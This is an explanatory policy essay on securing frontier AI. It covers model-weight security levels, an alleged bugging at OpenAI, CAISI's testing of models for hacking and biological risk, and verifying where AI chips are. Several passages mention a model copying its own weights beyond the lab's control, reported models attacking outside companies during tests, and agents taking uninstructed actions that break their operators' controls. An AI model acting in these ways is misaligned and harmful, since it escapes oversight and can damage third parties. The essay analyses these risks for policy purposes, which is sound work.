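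RAND is also less confident about SL5 than about the other levels. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop most of the attackers they are meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

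The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND doesn't say which security level any particular lab should reach. The right level depends on how dangerous or valuable a model is and whether similar abilities are available elsewhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copy doesn't stop others from getting them.

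Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for methods, matching those for weights. A lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, since protecting methods interferes more with daily work. At level 3, employees start to notice the restrictions. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish. Level 5 rules out remote work on protected methods and may require researchers to live on site.

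### Where labs and the government stand in 2026

*Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs don't publicly state their security level, but estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one expert's guess, but if it is roughly right, a determined Chinese intelligence operation could probably get past their defences.

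The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to close that gap by building prototypes and turning SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt. The labs' security teams also want better protection, but they are trying not to slow development. Most known frontier models from China, by contrast, have openly published weights, so American spies would have little reason to steal them, though they might still want to know what Chinese labs are planning.

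According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the US Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November 2026, under a memorandum dated 13 October, to protect American leadership in AI from compromise. Its targets include foreign states and criminal organisations that might misuse AI. Most of its work is coordinating investigations and prosecutions, which may deter thieves but doesn't make data centres harder to enter. The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI innovation without burdensome regulation, so the same programme covers both protection from spies and lighter regulation.

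### Why both sides want better security

People who want to beat China have reason to support protecting AI companies from espionage, because American companies spend years and billions of dollars on an advantage that a rival could steal for the price of an intelligence operation. They also have reason to protect methods as well as weights, because methods help China build future models.

People who worry mainly about harm have different fears, which don't all require the same level of security. If the main fear is that a terrorist group or a disgruntled employee will misuse a stolen model, SL3 is the relevant level, and it matches what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

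A model might also copy its own weights to computers outside the lab's control. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists this among the dangers because a system that spread this way could cause a catastrophic loss of control. Some defences work against both spies and misbehaving models. For example, RAND recommends physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slow copying by either.

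Security also makes a pause more useful. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model can help design a biological weapon, and stops developing the model. If another country has already stolen the weights, it can continue from the same point without the lab's safeguards. Preventing this requires security against states, which means SL4 or SL5.

Protecting methods is harder to justify as a form of caution. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A spy who obtained it before researchers published it could have made any language model more usable and better aligned with what people want. Keeping it secret would have preserved a commercial advantage but also kept a safety technique from everyone else. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share such techniques, which would be harder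 if a lab protected all its methods equally.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors allege he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room where staff discussed confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder* reports he faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors have not proven the allegations in court.

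OpenAI dismissed the engineer and, according to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would be a poor way to obtain terabytes of weights. If the allegation is true, the targets were plans and perhaps methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can leak through a brief conversation. Their experts considered human spying and careless talk the most serious threats to methods.

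The US had already prosecuted an alleged insider theft. In *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors alleged that the defendant was secretly working for two companies based in China.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the OpenAI case to argue for racing, saying it underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". He also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to keep the US ahead. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries were continuing to develop AI.

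After the force's first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the case showed how far people would go to replace American leadership. But he didn't say that a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable. A former AI researcher has separately claimed that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but he offered no evidence, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* points out.

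Even if a foreign government had planted the recorder, Clayton's conclusion wouldn't follow directly, because the case is a much better argument for security than for speed. Spying on a lab suggests that somebody values what the lab knows, which is some evidence of competition. But working faster doesn't make a lab harder to bug, and if its secrets leak, faster work gives the eavesdropper more information.

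### How better security could make a race worse

Marsh accepts that data centres built to SL5 would massively reduce the risk of weight theft. He still lists them among five policies he isn't confident about, because he thinks they could backfire in two ways.

One drawback of stronger security is that it removes the accidental transparency that poor security provides. A lab could begin an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, before anyone outside knew. Other governments would have no chance to object or prepare, and the American public might not either.

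Espionage is a bad way to provide transparency. It informs the governments with the best spies, and often gives them the technology too. Congress and independent safety researchers learn nothing when China breaks into an American lab. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, and espionage produces private knowledge. A government that sees only fragments may also overestimate the danger.

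Marsh is also concerned that a lab has less reason to push the frontier if it expects a quick theft. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model is worth 10 points to the US for every month that China has no equivalent, and the expense and risk of rushing to build it subtract 50 points. If China steals the model after three months, the model is worth 30 points, and the US would have done better not to rush. If good security forces China to spend eight months catching up, the model is worth 80 points, and the US does better by rushing.

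This is logically sound, but it may not describe today's labs well. They earn money from customers whether or not China has a stolen copy of their models. If the estimate in *Security* is right, they have also kept developing frontier models even though they couldn't keep out a top-priority state operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. Fear of theft evidently hasn't held the companies back much. It might matter more to a government deciding whether to pay for a national project whose main purpose is to get ahead of China.

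Theft can also make a leader hurry. If China can copy each new model within weeks, the US can't spend months on testing without losing its lead. Good security makes both rushing and pausing more worthwhile, because either way the US keeps what it has built. A lab's choice between them then depends on how much it cares about safety and who else is competing with it.

### What strict security costs

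Strict security slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. At SL5, a lab would put security ahead of keeping its systems running, even during a serious fault.

For someone who only wants the US to stay ahead, whether strict security is worthwhile might depend on how likely theft is. As a rough calculation, suppose strict security slows American research by 10 percent for a year while China keeps its pace. The US makes 10.8 months of progress instead of 12, so an eight-month lead shrinks to 6.8 months. If strict security prevents a theft that would have eliminated the whole lead, it is worthwhile when the chance of such a theft during the year is above 15 percent (1.2 divided by 8). The real threshold could be higher, since one stolen model wouldn't keep China level for long, or lower, since China might progress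 more slowly without stolen methods.

For someone who wants slower AI development, the lost 1.2 months may be a benefit, depending on whether safety research slows down too. Strict security divides information into compartments, so staff see only what they need for their own work. At the highest security level for methods, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this especially difficult in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Safety researchers could be hindered more than most, because explaining why a model misbehaves may require knowing how several other teams trained it.

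Compartments also give power to the few people who can see everything. Marsh worries that leaders in a national race could claim that strategy requires exclusive access to the best models and that transparency would slow the country. He thinks much of the danger of concentrated power comes from lab leaders acting in secret. The rules that stop an employee from telling a spy about a new model could also stop them from telling a journalist that the company is misusing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but a whistleblower who sees only one compartment may not know what there is to report.

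### Security with disclosure

A lab can keep its weights secret without hiding what its models can do or how fast its research is going. RAND suggests giving staff software that lets them use a model but not copy it, which would reduce the conflict between security and productivity. The same approach could let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it.

RAND's security standards already give some outsiders access to AI labs. SL2 requires external security reviews, and at SL3 an elite outside team tries to break in, with access to the lab's designs and code. These outsiders look for security weaknesses, not for dangerous models or runaway research. But a lab that can trust a vetted team with its code can hardly claim that all outside inspection is too risky.

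In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of their work, KUNR reports. Whether the accord prevents companies from secretly accelerating AI development will depend on what the reviewers see. A reviewer who examines only finished models before release could miss months of internal automated research.

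Marsh proposes a small joint committee of both houses of Congress, possibly for two years, to investigate what the labs are doing and how the US should prepare for very fast progress. The committee could call lab leaders to testify and demand confidential information, and it would have its own specialist staff. Marsh prefers a committee to Congress as a whole partly because it could discuss classified material in private. A committee whose members have different values would also make it harder for one company or one president to control the technology unnoticed.

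None of this would reassure China, which has little reason to believe an American committee's claim that nothing alarming is happening, and the committee couldn't publish its evidence. Marsh relies on the transparency agreement he wants with China to provide that reassurance. Without one, building to SL5 could protect the US from theft but make China more suspicious.

The US government has leverage to make domestic labs disclose their research. Labs probably can't reach SL5 without its help, so it could demand regular access to their research in return. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the highest security levels to start planning years ahead, and early talks with the government would be a natural time to agree on the conditions. But an arrangement with only the White House would share the secret with just one more party, which itself wants to win the race. That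 strengthens the argument for giving Congress access as well.

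## Government testing of models for biological and cyber dangers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, already tests new models from the leading American AI labs, often before the public can use them. It checks whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Labs take part voluntarily, and CAISI has no power to stop a release.

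People who fear catastrophe hope such tests will reveal a danger in time to act on it, and those who want to beat China can use the same tests to find out who is ahead.

### How an evaluation works

First, the lab gives CAISI access to a model. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program, which would leave evaluators unsure whether it could. Testing the unprotected version also shows what someone could do with stolen weights. Evaluators can test the ordinary version separately to see how easily a user can trick it into answering (jailbreaking).

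Next, the evaluators set tasks. Hacking is fairly easy to score because an attack on a practice network either works or doesn't. Biology is harder because nobody should grow a dangerous virus to check a model's instructions. Evaluators can instead ask the model expert-level questions, or watch people use it to attempt harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills.

The evaluators then compare the results with those of earlier models or of people working without AI. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 25 out of another 100 complete it with a model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With the same success rates but only 20 people in each group, the margin would be about 23 points, so the model might have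 made no difference. A trial large enough to give a clear result may take longer than a lab is willing to wait.

Finally, CAISI shares its findings with other agencies and with the developer, which can use them to improve the product. Specialists from across the government can join an evaluation or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Some testing can happen in classified settings.

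A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. If a model fails a task in ten out of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and an attacker can try far more than ten times. AI agents add another difficulty, which the researcher Sayash Kapoor illustrates in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) with an agent that books a flight. If evaluators only check that the booking is correct, they will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

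### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the office's core work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks stayed largely the same.

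In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump gave CAISI the important new task of evaluating China's most advanced models, publishing the results and assessing the state of international AI competition. NIST described this task when it published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST didn't break that number down by company or type of danger, and it gave no results.

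Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American lab was now taking part. Its list of five doesn't include Meta, although a Meta system was among those that hacked outside companies during tests in 2026, as Taylor notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

The Commerce Department took the announcement down within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link led to an error message on 11 May. The link later redirected to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. But deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and in June the law firm WilmerHale was still advising clients on how their existing agreements with CAISI would fit with new rules.

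CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

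In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testing office more money and attention.

### The order of June 2026

In early May 2026 the press reported that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a compulsory review of AI models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

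He signed a scaled-back version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to create classified tests for advanced hacking ability and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify.

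Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The government helps choose the partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Even so, a 30-day delay is only about an eighth of an eight-month lead over China, while 90 days would be more than a third. A delayed release doesn't necessarily slow development either, because the lab can keep working on its next model.

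The order explicitly bars using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that developers keep control over when they release a model. It also describes classified evaluation by national security agencies as new, but CAISI's May agreements already allowed classified testing, so the bigger changes are the secret threshold and the NSA's authority to apply it.

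Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had finished, but it didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). More than a month later, it still hadn't published anything (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

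The secrecy may favour large companies, because a small developer can't easily prepare for a test if only its biggest competitors have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left developers of open-source AI out of its preview of the framework. A coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. She wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently, while federal agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

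### What covers biology

The order covers testing only for hacking and doesn't mention biology. Government testing for biological dangers therefore still depends mainly on CAISI's voluntary agreements, with no equivalent of the NSA's threshold or the 30-day window.

The gap is strange because early warning may matter even more in biology. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. But a new model can start finding software flaws as soon as it is released, while a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials and laboratory skill. That might explain why officials dealt with hacking first, but not why they left biology out.

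CAISI has been working on better tests for weapons risks. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and chemical synthesis, where the same knowledge could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent.

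Scale also asked the models to judge how risky each question was. Their answers differed a lot from the experts' judgments, and the models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. Researchers didn't find more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected to.

DualChem is better evidence of what models know, and when they refuse, than of what a novice could do with their help. Someone can receive a correct chemical procedure and still fail to carry it out. Measuring actual uplift requires studies of people. In November, CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring it well, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027, so the final version will come out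 many months after the framework for cyber testing.

### What the tests have found

CAISI's most detailed recent reports are about Chinese models. In July 2026 it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. In one test, the model had to work through a simulated attack on a company network, a sequence of 32 steps ending with the theft of data. TechInformed gives the average results:

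| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 17 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 |

The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3 had done less than half the work by step 17. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

Four models with private weights that were tested earlier had completed the whole attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts. At a 60 percent success rate, an attacker who makes two independent attempts has an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

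The evaluators also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to NIST. That was better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest at hacking among models with published weights, but well below the leading American models. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of this work.

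These results suggest that the models best able to attack a company's network are American. Readers worried about China will see an American lead, but the finding should worry anyone whose main fear is misuse. The American figure is an average of unnamed models, so the public can't tell which companies have the most to fix.

CAISI also measures the gap between the two countries. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This matches the Institute for Progress's estimate of the US lead.

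To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, as NIST (2026) explains. In general,

new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained / 400).

If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 200 points better has a 76 percent chance, and one 400 points better has a 91 percent chance, or odds of 10 to 1. CAISI can turn such scores into a time lag by checking when American models reached a similar level. The DeepSeek comparison covers only publicly released models, so the gap could be larger or smaller if labs in either country have better unreleased systems.

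### One evaluation, several uses

A bank can treat the Kimi K3 results as a warning that its attackers may soon use a free model that breaks into weakly defended networks. The warning comes too late to change the release, because Moonshot has already published the weights. Better safeguards wouldn't have solved the problem either, because users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around them, as NIST says about GLM-5.2.

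Government buyers can use similar results to decide which AI products are safe enough to purchase. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. This gives labs some reason to fix problems found in voluntary tests, because they might lose federal customers if they refuse.

The comparison with China can support either racing or caution. Officials who learn that DeepSeek is eight months behind may feel there is time to let labs spend longer on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports this, since states in it compete less when they discover they are far apart. But officials could also use the figure to justify tighter export controls, or treat any narrowing of the gap as a reason to hurry.

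Tests of a model's hacking ability can also help the US attack other countries. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, and under the June order it may get to study a powerful model before almost anyone outside the lab. The administration's cyber strategy calls for using American capabilities in offensive and defensive missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether those limits rule out offensive use.

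These tests mostly measure what a model can do when someone tells it to. They are weaker evidence of whether it will attack somebody without instructions, which is closer to what people mean by loss of control. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA published voluntary guidance on that danger. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. The agencies advise labs to expect agents to find weaknesses in their restrictions. They also advise labs to start or resume a training run only when the lab's leaders are satisfied after a risk assessment. This advice includes a reason to stop, although the lab decides when it applies.

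### Whether a test that can't delay a release is cautious

Labs that join voluntary testing make some of the sacrifices that caution requires. They spend staff time, give outsiders access to a valuable model, and may delay a release by a few weeks. Testing may cause no delay if the government does it while the lab is still preparing the model for release.

Whether testing lowers the risk depends on what people do with the results. An invented example shows when information alone can change a lab's behaviour. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous, and it would lose 8 points by fixing the model. The rest of the world would lose 100 points if the lab released a dangerous model, but the lab considers only its own losses. CAISI then runs a test that is always right and finds that the model is dangerous.

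| Lab's own loss if it releases a dangerous model | Expected loss before the test | Expected loss after the test | Lab's decision after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 50 | Fixes the model |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | Releases it anyway |
| 5, plus 10 if CAISI has published the result | 0.5 | 15 | Fixes the model |

Before the test, the lab would release the model in all three cases, because its expected loss is below 8. In the first case, release would be a mistake by the lab's own standards, so a private report is enough to stop it. In the second, a private report does not change the lab's decision, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Publishing the test result can change that decision without giving anyone a veto, if customers, investors or courts punish labs that ignore such results.

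Real labs sometimes behave as in the first case. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their training without a regulator's order after learning that their models had attacked outside companies. But the labs controlled those models at the time, so the attacks threatened their reputations and exposed them to lawsuits. If a stranger used a released model to help design a biological weapon, the lab's responsibility would be harder to prove, and most of the loss would fall on other people. So the pauses are only moderately good evidence that labs would delay a release because of a private warning about misuse.

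CAISI says its agreements drive voluntary product improvements, which is plausible. If a government hacker shows engineers how to get past a safeguard, the engineers have good reason to fix it when the fix takes little work. A lab's caution is tested much more when a fix takes a lot of work and delays a major release, and a list of improvements wouldn't show how often labs make those fixes.

Information from testing can also help people outside the lab reduce harm. Under the June order, the Treasury and other agencies are to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws with the help of AI companies and coordinates the patches. Agencies are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a warning leads a hospital to fix its systems before criminals get a similar model, it has reduced the danger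 even if the lab never delayed a release. This is the best argument for testing without a veto, but it applies much better to hacking than to biology, which has no equivalent of a software patch.

Voluntary testing may well not be enough. A lab that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, so the government might not see the most worrying models. Secrecy makes this worse. In August members of Congress asked why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing research. It has since released the draft guide on uplift, but customers can't learn from a guide to testing whether a particular model is safe.

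The administration has also considered weakening the penalties that would make labs act on what they learn. At a November meeting of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, officials recommended that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet citing Bloomberg. Such a limit might well bring in more information, but it would also reduce a lab's losses from a dangerous model, which moves the policy from the first row of the table towards the second.

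A power to block releases would solve some of these problems and create others. Labs might avoid looking for dangers that could lead the government to stop them. There is also a realistic risk that officials would use the power to punish companies they dislike. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. If the same administration could veto models based on secret tests, Anthropic would have difficulty proving that a veto was unfair.

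Hendrycks and colleagues want testing to be mandatory, which would at least stop labs from opting out. A government can require a test without requiring permission to release, and it can publish the result. Lawmakers could also give it a narrow power to delay a release, subject to appeal in court, when a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. People who mainly want to stay ahead of China would probably accept a required test more easily than an open-ended delay.

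Publishing more would make any of these arrangements easier to trust, but it can also weaken the tests. Taylor, a former White House science official, wants public, standardised tests with results that people can understand. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models learn to do well on widely available ones. CAISI could partly meet both demands by keeping the questions secret but publishing its methods, its danger thresholds and each model's overall results, except where those results would help someone build a weapon.

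## Verifying where AI chips are

How long the US stays eight months ahead depends partly on how many advanced chips China can get. US export controls restrict sales of these chips to China, but many arrive anyway. Even Nvidia, which designs most of them, now accepts this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

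Location verification could reveal which buyers pass their chips on. The US could use it to enforce its export bans, or to sell more chips abroad with less risk. A more complete version could also help the US and China police an agreement to limit AI.

### Smuggling through third countries

The US lets companies in many countries buy chips that can't be sold to China. A company in Southeast Asia can buy servers legally and resell them, and after a few more sales the servers may be in a Chinese data centre. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists shipments through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities among the routes still active in September 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators that the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling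 in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave new urgency to efforts in Congress to stop smuggling. A headline linked from Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* puts the alleged trade at $2.5 billion and mentions fake servers, but neither the sum nor the method has been established.

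The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after some inspections were blocked. Megaspeed says it obeys US export law, Infobae reports. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

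Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI finds evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations alone, although Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant in October.

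If the median estimate is right, China has 50% more compute than it would have without smuggling. Without smuggling, IFP's figure for the American advantage would have been fifteenfold instead of tenfold. Based on IFP's estimate for tighter chip controls, that difference would add perhaps a month to the US lead. Location checks wouldn't recover that month immediately, because they mostly prevent future smuggling and wouldn't remove the chips already in China. The gain would be larger if smuggling would otherwise have increased.

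### Inspections, certificates and timed signals

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes such visits as effective but expensive, and therefore recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less, but a dishonest operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI.

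Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre are missing, checking 30 chip locations at random gives about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Inspectors also need to make sure the hardware works. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, companies can pass audits with replica servers that don't function while the real chips are somewhere else.

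Surprise also matters in inspections. The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on location verification, describes its inspections only as "periodic". Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this.

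A company can also certify that it still has its chips. This makes most sense when an American cloud company runs its own data centre abroad, since it has staff on site and a lot to lose from lying to the US government. It makes much less sense for a reseller, which gives up control of the chips when it sells them. A July 2025 draft of the bill therefore accepts certificates only from companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries, and only if they keep continuous and secure control of the chips.

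The third option is to locate the chip by timing its response to a signal. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a signal and measures how long it takes to return a cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already demonstrated this on H100 chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is very little compared with the value of the industry's smuggled goods, which may be billions of dollars.

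### What a timed reply proves

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The signal had to go both ways, so it spent at most 2.5 milliseconds on each leg, and the chip can't be more than 750 km away. In general,

maximum distance in km = 300 × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2.

| Reply time | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
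|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | No |
| 5 ms | 750 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Yes, in the south |

A 5-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't in China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. The reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, because parts of all three are within 750 km, but a rough location is enough if the aim is only to rule out China.

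The real distance is usually shorter than the maximum. Light in fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip in the example is probably less than 500 km away. The calculation uses the speed in a vacuum so that nobody can defeat the check with a faster connection.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret. The chip may be in southern China, or it may be in Malaysia on a busy network. Since delays can only make a chip look farther away, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. One 5-millisecond reply among a hundred slow ones shows that the chip was nearby at that moment. If every reply is slow for weeks, someone should visit the data centre.

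In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) points out that cheats face the same limit, because they can add delay but can't remove it. They would need another way to make a distant chip seem close. For example, if they extracted the secret key that identifies a chip, a computer in Singapore could use it to answer for the chip while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The check therefore depends on how well that key is protected.

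Comparing a chip's distances from several landmark servers can narrow down its location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (roughly 32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so small delays matter a lot.

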